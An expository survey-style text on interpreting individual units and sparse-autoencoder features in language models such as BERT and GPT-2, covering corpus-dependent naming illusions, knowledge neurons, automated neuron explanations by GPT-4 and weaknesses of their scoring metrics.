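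Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, give another reason to be careful with this vector. They studied it in a sister version of BERT, after one additional layer, and found that its units are extremely correlated. A single direction accounted for more than half the variance, and three accounted for 76%. If that also holds one layer earlier, 25 units amount to far fewer than 25 independent cases.

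The main directions also didn't track anything much like a concept. Nikolaev and Padó found short quoted lines such as "With what?" at one end of the third direction and long first-person narrative sentences at the other. This direction's correlation with sentence length was 0.57. They attribute this pattern to BERT's training, which included judging whether one sentence follows another. Information about the kind of text a sentence belongs to helps with that task. A unit that tracks such properties could easily pick out very different-looking sentences on a question site and in a novel.

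A unit may not need training to look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a 2025 test in which a BERT with random weights, run on 300 sentences from IMDB reviews, had components that correlated with sentiment. A correlation found in a trained network on film reviews therefore needs to be compared with results from an untrained one.

### Local, corpus-wide and global concepts

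Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts by how much of the space they cover. A *local* concept describes only one small region, such as the 20 highest points in one corpus. A *dataset-level* concept holds throughout one corpus, so that sentences in the middle of the range express it more than those at the bottom. A *global* concept holds throughout every corpus.

A list of a unit's top activators can't show whether its concept is local, dataset-level or global. Suppose the top of the list for Wikipedia is all about battles. If articles about wars without battles score in the middle and articles about plants score at the bottom, the concept may be something like "armed conflict", and it is dataset-level because it holds across the corpus. If the middle has no common theme, the concept is local. Checking whether a dataset-level concept is global requires other corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues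 looked at which words become more frequent as activation rises in each corpus, and found tentative evidence that some trends hold in more than one. So they don't claim that every direction in BERT changes its meaning with the corpus.

They worked mainly on the last layer. Layers 2 and 7 seemed similar, but they checked these only informally.

### A unit for insults and legal phrases

An invented unit has an activation of 5 on legal phrases such as "the aforementioned party", 4 on insults and 0 on everything else. Each corpus has at least 20 examples of each kind of phrase it contains, and the film reviews contain no legal phrases.

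| Corpus | Insults in the top 20 | Legal phrases in the top 20 | Obvious name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 0 | insults |
| Court records | 0 | 20 | legal language |
| Both together | 0 | 20 | legal language |

Both names describe their lists perfectly. The court records may well quote some insults, but these score 4 and never reach the top 20.

The usual precautions don't help a researcher who has only film reviews. On new reviews, the name "insults" predicts the unit's activation without error. If the network relies on the unit to grade insulting reviews, erasing the unit will confirm that too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the BERT illusion as a subtle kind of polysemanticity, and that description fits this unit. The InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars was easier to detect because one photo collection contained both.

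The last row of the table is perhaps the most important, because it shows that pooling corpora isn't enough. The pooled list looks as tidy as the other two but contains none of the insults. To find them, a researcher has to make a separate list for each corpus or look below the top of the pooled list.

How broadly to name a unit studied only on the Stanford treebank depends on what the network learned from. The 2013 tensor network learned only from treebank phrases. It has no trained vector for a legal term that never occurs in film reviews, so its response to one would be arbitrary, and "insults" would be as complete a name as its training could support. BERT learned from novels and an encyclopedia, so a researcher who runs it on the treebank sees only part of what its units learned to do, and should name a unit "insults, in film reviews". The sentiment neuron is between these two cases.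 Its network learned from reviews of all kinds of products, and the unit was tested on reviews too, so the tests support "sentiment in reviews" better than "sentiment".

### What a pooled corpus finds

In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) ran 82 million sentences through BERT and, for each unit, kept the 10,000 that activated it most. Books and Wikipedia supplied 40 million each. The rest came from tweets, film reviews, newsgroups and news stories.

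For some units, one source was overrepresented among the top sentences. Social media supplied 82.2% of the top sentences for unit 200 in layer 6, although tweets make up only about 2% of the collection. The unit's typical words include "lol" and "haha". If the collection had contained only Wikipedia, at least four-fifths of these top sentences would have been different, and Oba and colleagues would surely not have named the unit "social media".

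They named another unit "positive" because 80.2% of its sentences had a positive label. But the first word in its published list of frequent words is "chapter", ahead of "love" and "welcome", and its most frequent word pattern is "chapter" three times over. The unit apparently responds both to cheerful tweets and to something like book chapter headings, and the name "positive" describes only the part of the list that came with sentiment labels.

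Oba and colleagues also checked how much text the lists need. After about two million sentences from Wikipedia, 96% of the entries in an average unit's top 1,000 no longer changed. This shows only that more Wikipedia text would change the lists little. A few units, including one for the United States, kept acquiring new top sentences after millions more. Oba and colleagues recommend varied text for anyone using a smaller amount.

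### Units for single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which appeared in the same month as the illusion paper, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) found small groups of BERT units, which they called *knowledge neurons*, tied to particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. This finding seems to contradict the illusion paper.

Their units are in the feed-forward part of each layer, a small two-step network that processes every word position separately. BERT base has 3,072 such units in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in all. To test a fact, they hid the answer ("The capital of Ireland is ___") and recorded the units at the hidden position. They scored each unit by

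Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of this one unit's value, P′ is its derivative, and w̄ is the value the unit normally takes on the prompt. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Because the integral adds up the slope of P all the way from 0 to w̄, it has a simple solution:

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

The score is therefore the drop in probability from erasing the unit. Unlike saliency, it can be large even when the curve is flat at w̄.

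Each fact had an average of 8.63 differently worded prompts. Dai and colleagues kept the units that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most of a fact's prompts, adjusting the required share of prompts until about two to five units remained. For comparison, they repeated the selection with plain activation as the score.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Units per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
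| Units shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Units shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when erased | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The right-hand column shows that the most active units are largely the same whatever the fact is, and that the answer hardly depends on them.

The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues had chosen the units using a score that picks out those whose erasure lowers the probability. The rise after doubling is better evidence, as is an experiment with whole types of fact. When they disabled 20 units associated with places of birth, BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 106.6% on prompts about birthplaces and by only 1.1% on other prompts. For the three other types of fact they tried, perplexity on unrelated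 prompts rose by between 4% and 10%.

They also collected sentences from the web. The units' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mention both halves of the fact, 0.019 on sentences that mention only the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. For the two Dublin units, "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" scored 5.77, while a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination scored 1.27.

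### Can both results be right?

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that activate a given unit, while Dai and colleagues looked for the units that a given fact depends on. The invented unit shows how different the results can be. A search that started with insults would find this unit. Erasing it would hurt predictions about insults, and insults would activate it far more than random sentences do, so it would pass as an "insult neuron" even though it responds more strongly to legal phrases.

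The real knowledge neurons could also have other meanings that this corpus doesn't reveal. Dai and colleagues ranked the Dublin sentences only against other sentences that mention both Dublin and Ireland, so the ranking can't show whether something unrelated activates the units more. The low average on random sentences doesn't rule this out. If 1% of them produced an activation of 5 and the rest about −0.07, the average would still be −0.018. In the control sentences, Dai and colleagues hid random words, not names or places. A unit that responds whenever the missing word is a place name would therefore activate more on the Dublin sentences than on the controls, even if it encoded nothing about Dublin.

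The paper's own figures suggest that the units aren't exclusive to single facts. If each fact's four units were picked at random from all 36,864, two facts would share about 0.0005 units on average. Unrelated facts actually share 0.09, nearly 200 times as many, so some units must belong to a great many facts.

Depth probably explains little of the apparent conflict, since most knowledge neurons are in the top layers and Bolukbasi and colleagues used the last one. But knowledge neurons are feed-forward units, while Bolukbasi and colleagues studied individual numbers in the residual stream. Each feed-forward unit passes through its own nonlinear function, so there is more reason to expect it to have an individual meaning. The two groups also recorded different word positions. Knowledge neurons were recorded at the hidden word, where the model has to predict a specific answer, rather than at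 the marker at the start. These differences could make knowledge neurons more specific than the units in the illusion study, though nobody can tell how much more without annotating their top activators in several corpora.

The results also depend on the method used to select units. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several selection methods on a model that handles images and text. Suppressing the units chosen by one method did the least damage to other knowledge, but it also had less effect on the fact those units supposedly stored.

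In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, where there is no fact to store. BERT had to choose between a singular word ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those") before a noun. The method identified one unit for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and a second unit for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Suppressing the plural unit also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the researchers hadn't used these words to find it.

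Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together. "Plural" would be a natural name for it, and that label held up in a test on new words. But suppressing the unit also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is fine) and only occurs more often with plural nouns. They draw the same conclusion about knowledge neurons, which they think store patterns of wording rather than knowledge. For example, "Dublin" very often occurs near "capital" and "Ireland".

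The effects were also small. Suppressing the number units changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of the sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Dai and colleagues' own edits had replaced a fact with a new one in 34.4% of cases. The units clearly contribute to the answer, but it usually depends more on the rest of the network.

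### Tests on newer models

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own units may escape the illusion. Each unit promotes one particular next word, which makes a stable meaning more likely, and the top prompts come from the Pile, a mixture of many corpora. Every unit's top prompts included text from at least two of these corpora, which rules out a pattern peculiar to one source. However, the Pile pools its sources, and the analysis covers only prompts that activate each unit near its maximum, so a weaker second meaning could remain hidden, as the insults do.

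*NeuronScope* (2026) also pools its text, from chats and web pages, to describe units in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It can assign a unit several concepts rather than only one. This suits the units that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, as long as the text for each meaning activates the unit strongly enough to appear in the pooled list.

Better evidence comes from studies that choose units on one corpus and test them on another. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports small sets of feed-forward units that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or state something false or unsupported. The units were chosen using simple quiz questions, but they also predicted hallucinations in specialised fields and on questions about things that don't exist. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the analysis with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, on three sets of questions.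 The selected units predicted hallucinations in both models. But the selection was only moderately stable when the data were resampled, and 19 of the 22 units selected in Gemma correlated strongly with others (above 0.7 in absolute value). So a group of units can keep its meaning across corpora while the evidence for any one member stays weak. Similarly, in the sentiment neuron case, the classifier still worked without the unit it had ranked first.

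Directions from sparse autoencoders don't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Features that worked on one set of questions transferred inconsistently to others, and only a few did as well on the new questions as an ordinary classifier trained on the residual stream.

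The corpus can even determine which features an autoencoder learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, describes an attempt to reconstruct the known direction associated with refusing requests in a small Qwen chat model. An autoencoder trained on web text had no feature that matched this direction well, presumably because web pages contain few refusals. The report proposes training a new autoencoder on chats.

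## Names written by language models, and tests of those names

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers with 6,400 feed-forward units in each. At five minutes per unit, one person would need almost 13 years of full-time work to name all 307,200. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the names instead. They scored each name by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the unit's activations.

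### How GPT-4 names a unit and scores the name

The procedure, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe it, works like this:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from its training text, and the researchers record each unit's activation at every token.
2. For each unit, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to each token, and writes a short description.
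3. A second GPT-4, the simulator, receives the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the unit's activation at every token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The score depends heavily on which new excerpts the simulator is given. Most units are rarely active, so random text may contain nothing to predict. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version of the same procedure with 640 tokens per score, and note that a random sample this small will usually contain no strong activations. A unit that is active on one token in 10,000 has only a 6% chance of being active in 640 random tokens. To reduce this problem, Bills and colleagues also computed a score on five top-activating and five random excerpts. According to class notes by Atkinson and Feucht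 (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the scores are generally quite low, and the mixed ones are more encouraging.

The mixture makes it possible to score well without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the units, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average score of 0.160. A rule that ignores both the name and the text, and predicts activity throughout the five top excerpts, scored 0.227. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it wasn't told which excerpts were which. Chen's averages imply that roughly four-fifths of GPT-4's score came from distinguishing between tokens within an excerpt. Still, 0.160 is low by comparison, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

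OpenAI's short summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 units had names scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of names scored poorly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. GPT-4 also wrote worse names than people did.

Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4 writing the names and a weaker model, GPT-3.5, as the simulator. Randomly chosen units scored 0.121 on average. Units that had scored above 0.35 the first time averaged only 0.228. The weaker simulator explains part of this drop, but some units had probably also scored high by chance the first time.

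Five of the researchers then rated names for units from this higher-scoring group, after looking at the units' activations on OpenAI's website. They rated GPT-4's names about 4.4 out of 5 on average. So even people who work on the problem can find a name convincing when it predicts only about 5% of the variance.

### Testing the highest-scoring names

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 names that scored at least 0.8, checking whether each unit is active on everything its name describes and on nothing else.

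To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the name and write a sentence using each. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the name. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

On average, the units were active on 64% of the examples that fit their names (precision), and 50% of the examples that activated them fit the names (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for names paired with random units. The names therefore contain information, but they are often wrong, even though this group is the best 0.6%. One unit named for days of the week was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Another, named for four-digit years, responded to 1959 and to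 a sentence about revamping a website, but not to 2003.

The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote the names from the strongest activations, so some of the false negatives may be weak responses that the names were never meant to cover. The test also gives rare and common words equal weight, so a unit that responds only to the most common examples of its name would do better on ordinary text than on this test.

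Within the group of 300, higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), though restricting the sample to scores of 0.8 and above would weaken any relationship. Huang and colleagues explain how a high score can hide false positives. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts, so the name will almost certainly get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

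Some names are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's names contain the phrase "related to". If the name is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a question mark could be a correct example or a false positive, depending on how one reads "specifically". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

### Do the named units affect the output?

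Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the units for the concepts in their names. Suppose a unit carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". They would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the unit's activation, and insert it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the model uses the unit as its name describes, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

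They did this for groups of units whose names mention numbers, verbs, times or locations. These names make up 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. For each task, they ranked the units in a layer by GPT-4's score for the concept and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer.

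Swapping the units that GPT-4 had named for the concept had about the same effect as swapping randomly chosen ones, except on tasks involving numbers. Ranking units by how strongly their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts worked much better. In the first layer, the top fifth of this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but that fifth contained 1,280 units. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one unit changed the model's answer.

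The names could be true even though single swaps failed, because other units may carry the same information, as in the network with the sentiment neuron. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence against the names, although the better ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. That ranking relied only on activations, so the activations evidently contained information about which units matter that was missing from the names and their scores.

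Bills and colleagues had proposed a related test of their own. It replaces a unit's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model is running, and computes

1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

where D measures how far the model's output moves from normal when the unit takes its predicted values, or its average value throughout. A result of 1 means that the predictions work as well as the real activations. This test was expensive, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect result would show only that the name predicts the activations well enough to preserve the output, and the model could still be using the unit for something else that goes with the named concept.

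### An invented name that looks right

Suppose a collection of film reviews contains 10,000 words, and a unit is active on 100 of them. The 20 words that activate it most strongly are all negative adjectives, such as "tedious", "sluggish" and "overlong", so a language model names it "negative adjectives". Of the 100 words that activate it, 60 are negative adjectives. But the reviews contain 300 negative adjectives, and the unit is inactive on the other 240. The name fits 60% of the words that activate the unit, and only 20% of the negative adjectives in the reviews activate it.

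A test on the top 20 words and 20 random words would probably not reveal this. The name is wrong for 280 words (the 240 inactive adjectives and the 40 active words of other kinds), which make up 2.8% of the text. There is a 57% chance that 20 random words include none of them and the name gets a perfect score. Accuracy is also misleading, because the name is correct for 97.2% of all the words, while a name that predicts no activity is correct for 99%.

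The errors can suggest a better name. Suppose the inactive adjectives include "ugly" and "cruel", while the active words that aren't adjectives include "drags" and "yawning". The unit may then respond to complaints that a film is slow. If 110 words fit that description and the unit is active on 90 of them, the two names compare as follows:

| Name | Active words that fit | Fitting words that are active | Correlation over the whole text |
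|---|---|---|---|
| negative adjectives | 60% | 20% | 0.34 |
| complaints that the film is slow | 90% | 82% | 0.86 |

Both names fit the top 20 perfectly, so no amount of care in reading that list would have favoured the second.

Researchers can also test a naming method on artificial units whose meaning they know. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of a method called Summarize and Score. Each artificial unit measured how similar a text is to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". The method recovered the right description for 88% of these units, and for about 67% when the researchers restricted the text or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the results are inflated, because the text used to find top activators came from the same dataset as the phrases. The artificial units also each have only one meaning, which makes them easier to describe than many real ones.

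### Replacing units with learned features

If a network spreads its features over many units, good names for single units may not exist. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for better things to name. It is a small network that rebuilds a hidden vector h from a larger set of numbers, most of which are zero:

f = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are offsets. Each number in f is the activation of one learned *feature*, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

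‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ

The first part of the formula keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any one token. Because it has several times as many features as units, the autoencoder can separate meanings that share a unit. But neither part of the formula rewards a feature for having a meaning that people can name.

Researchers name these features much as they name units. The research group EleutherAI estimates that naming 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its software and the model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

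Bills and colleagues searched for better directions in another way. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 name it, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions made from the name, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's units, so the layer contains directions that fit GPT-4's names well. But the search changed each direction to raise its score, so comparing these directions with unadjusted units isn't fair.

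### Do the features' names pass the same tests?

Features' names predict their activations to some extent. Chen took 49 features from GPT-2 small and cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text so that the position of an activation provided no clues. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then predicted the activations from the names. The average correlation between its predictions and the actual activations was 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the names among the features. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the correct names and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

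The same two models scored 0.197 and 0.125 on units of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4's names for them. Scores were higher for the features, but the features and units come from different models, and the excerpts were chosen differently. Even a score of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variance, much less than one would expect if each feature had one clear meaning.

Many published scores for features are much higher because they come from easier tests. In *detection*, a language model reads whole excerpts and judges which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model reads excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the name. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting units and features, stores many fuzzing results. Chen found that the language models' judgements averaged 0.838 accuracy for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, with positive and negative excerpts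 weighted equally.

A rule that ignores the name and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored higher, at 0.979. It works because the site cuts 17-token excerpts around each strong activation, so the peak is usually on the middle token. Neuronpedia doesn't keep the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If their positions in the negative excerpts were random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

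Too few excerpts could reveal whether the language models used these shortcuts, so we don't know whether they did. The shortcuts don't seem to have changed the order of the features much. Jev's scores on the site's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the cleaner ones. The shortcuts are more worrying for a scorer trained on the site's excerpts. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens activate a feature, once with the features' names and once without them. Without the names, it reached 83% of the score it reached with them.

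Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights, before training. A larger language model named 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the names. The scores did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones.

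A likely reason is that even a random network passes on some information about which token it has received. A feature for one particular word can therefore exist without the network having learned anything. The name "the word 'fact'" might describe such a feature perfectly and deserve its high score, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned a concept of facts.

### Scores that change with the sample

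A single score can also be unreliable because it depends on which examples happened to come up. In 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they computed the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

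ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

A value near 1 means that the same features keep getting the high scores. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores lack this consistency. The table lists results for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. *Purity*, the last column, measures whether the excerpts that fit a name have the highest activations.

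| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the name | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Model that wrote the name | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random sample of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

Rewording a name hardly affects its score, except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changes the results greatly. With simulation, detection or purity, the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable of the four scores overall and fuzzing unreliable throughout.

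A feature's scores may differ between corpora because the feature really responds to different things in different kinds of text, as the units in the BERT study did. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Averages over many features varied much less. For detection on Pythia, they stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Researchers can therefore use these scores to describe a large group of features, but they need far more examples per feature to identify the ones with the best names.

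### What a public feature page shows

Neuronpedia's page for one feature includes the working notes of the language model that named it. The model received lists of the tokens with the highest activations, the tokens that followed them, the surrounding text, and the output words that the feature makes more likely. The top tokens were all "fact", with some variation in capitalization. The surrounding text included "factsheets", "fact-checking", "factories" and "factoextra", the name of a software package.

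The notes first connect the feature with factual statements and checking facts, but later give "'fact' followed by common word parts" as the better name. "Factories" supports the second name over the first, since factories have nothing to do with facts. But most current language models compute the activation at a token from only that token and the text before it. If this model does too, the feature can't detect what follows "fact", and the second name would describe a pattern in the examples that the feature doesn't respond to.

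The notes set aside the list of output words because it was too varied, with words from many languages. All the remaining evidence comes from the feature's strongest activations. Simple tests would add a lot to this evidence, such as checking whether "the fact that" activates the feature as strongly as "factories", and whether "evidence" and "proof" activate it at all.

A Neuronpedia page for an ordinary unit, number 387 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, shows four names, all marked as having no scores. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one, which is about numbers in sports scores and statistics. Users of the site contributed the other three. One mentions sports scores, team names and the phrase "is a", another is "Number that is smaller than the previous one", and the last is "Phrases saying what something is".

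The names about sports scores and smaller numbers could easily come from the same examples, because reports often give the winner's score first. A sentence about a price falling from nine dollars to four would help tell them apart. The name about "what something is" seems to describe an unrelated meaning, which GPT-4 Turbo's name leaves out.

### Several names for one unit

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, separates such meanings by looking at why a unit became active. Instead of adding up the products of a feed-forward unit's inputs h and weights w, Foote keeps them separate:

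e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …)

Two texts can give a unit the same activation through different products of weight and input. Suppose the unit's weights are (1, 1, 0) and the texts' inputs are (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3). The products are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Both sum to 4, but they share no nonzero entry, so the unit responded to different inputs. The inputs look more alike than the products because both contain the 3, which the unit multiplies by 0.

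Foote applied this to every feed-forward unit in GPT-2 small, using up to 100 examples per unit that each reached at least 75% of the unit's highest known activation. Grouping the examples by their products gave tighter and better separated groups than using the original inputs. For one unit, examples of the main meaning outnumbered those of a second meaning by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading a short list would probably have missed the second. The method would also help with the invented unit that responds to legal phrases at 5 and insults at 4, because the insults reach 80% of the maximum, which is above the 75% cutoff. It would still miss a meaning that produces only weak activations.

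In *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, a language model reads the strongest examples and writes a broad description that includes every plausible pattern. The system splits this description into single conditions and groups the similar ones. It then scores a name for each group and has a language model revise the name based on past scores, repeating this about five times.

The system found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per unit, depending on the model and layer. The final names scored between 0.39 and 0.66, about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the first versions. This test is easier than the one on which GPT-4's names scored 0.160, because each name only has to fit the examples that belong to its own meaning.

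The number of meanings per unit is also less certain than it seems. The system groups parts of a written description, not the activations themselves, so a model that writes longer descriptions could produce more "meanings" for the same unit. Units averaged about five meanings in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. This difference could be real, but grouping the same units' examples by Foote's method would help check it.

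### Names based on what a unit does

All these names describe the text that activates a unit, but not the unit's function. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a unit that is active on full stops might make later layers capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. "Full stops" would be an accurate name in either case.

Another method names a unit by its effect on the output. The unit adds a multiple of a fixed direction d to the residual stream. If uᵥ is the direction the model uses to score v as the next word, then uᵥ·d estimates how much the unit directly raises that score. The words with the highest values form a second list to compare with the top activators. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) developed names of this kind in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

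The estimate covers only the direct effect. A unit in an early layer may act mainly through later units, so its list of output words can look meaningless, as the list for the "fact" feature did. Comparing the model's text with and without an increase in the unit's activation would include the indirect effects. But an unusually large increase can produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use, which is already a problem with steering emotion directions.

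Some newer methods work without lists by inserting a hidden vector into a language model in place of a word and prompting the model to describe what the word means. This is fast and can work on a single activation, but a fluent answer may reflect the prompt or a common association more than the vector. The descriptions therefore need the same tests as any other name, including a test with shuffled vectors.

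### Negation and context

Most of these tests are bad at catching names that leave out the surrounding words. Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" unit in GPT-2 XL, and noticed that GPT-4's names tended to be too broad. Suppose a unit is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but is named "the word 'stop'". The name fits all the top activators. If one in 200 excerpts contains "stop", there is about a 2.5% chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it, so simulation will almost never reveal the mistake. Detection has the same weakness if the negative excerpts are random. Huang and colleagues' test would probably reveal the mistake, because most of the 20 sentences that GPT-3.5 writes about "stop" wouldn't contain "don't".

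The opposite case is harder. Suppose a unit is active on "good" except after "not", and its name is "the word 'good'". If 5% of the uses of "good" are negated, the name has a precision of 95%, a recall of 100% and a correlation of about 0.97 over the whole corpus. Scoring the name on millions of words wouldn't help, because the exceptions would still be rare. GPT-3.5's 20 sentences might include one negated example, or none. But the effect of "not" may be the most important fact about the unit for someone studying sentiment.

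Short excerpts also make names harder to judge. A 17-token Neuronpedia excerpt centered on the peak activation shows only eight tokens before it. The person or model judging a name may not see an earlier clause that affected the activation, so the unit can seem inconsistent when it is responding to text outside the excerpt.

A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the context, such as "the acting is good" and "the acting is not good", and report the results for each kind of context separately. None of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues compared does this. The pairs would also allow a causal test. A researcher could copy the unit's activation at "good" from one sentence to the same word in the other and check whether the model's judgement of the acting changes.
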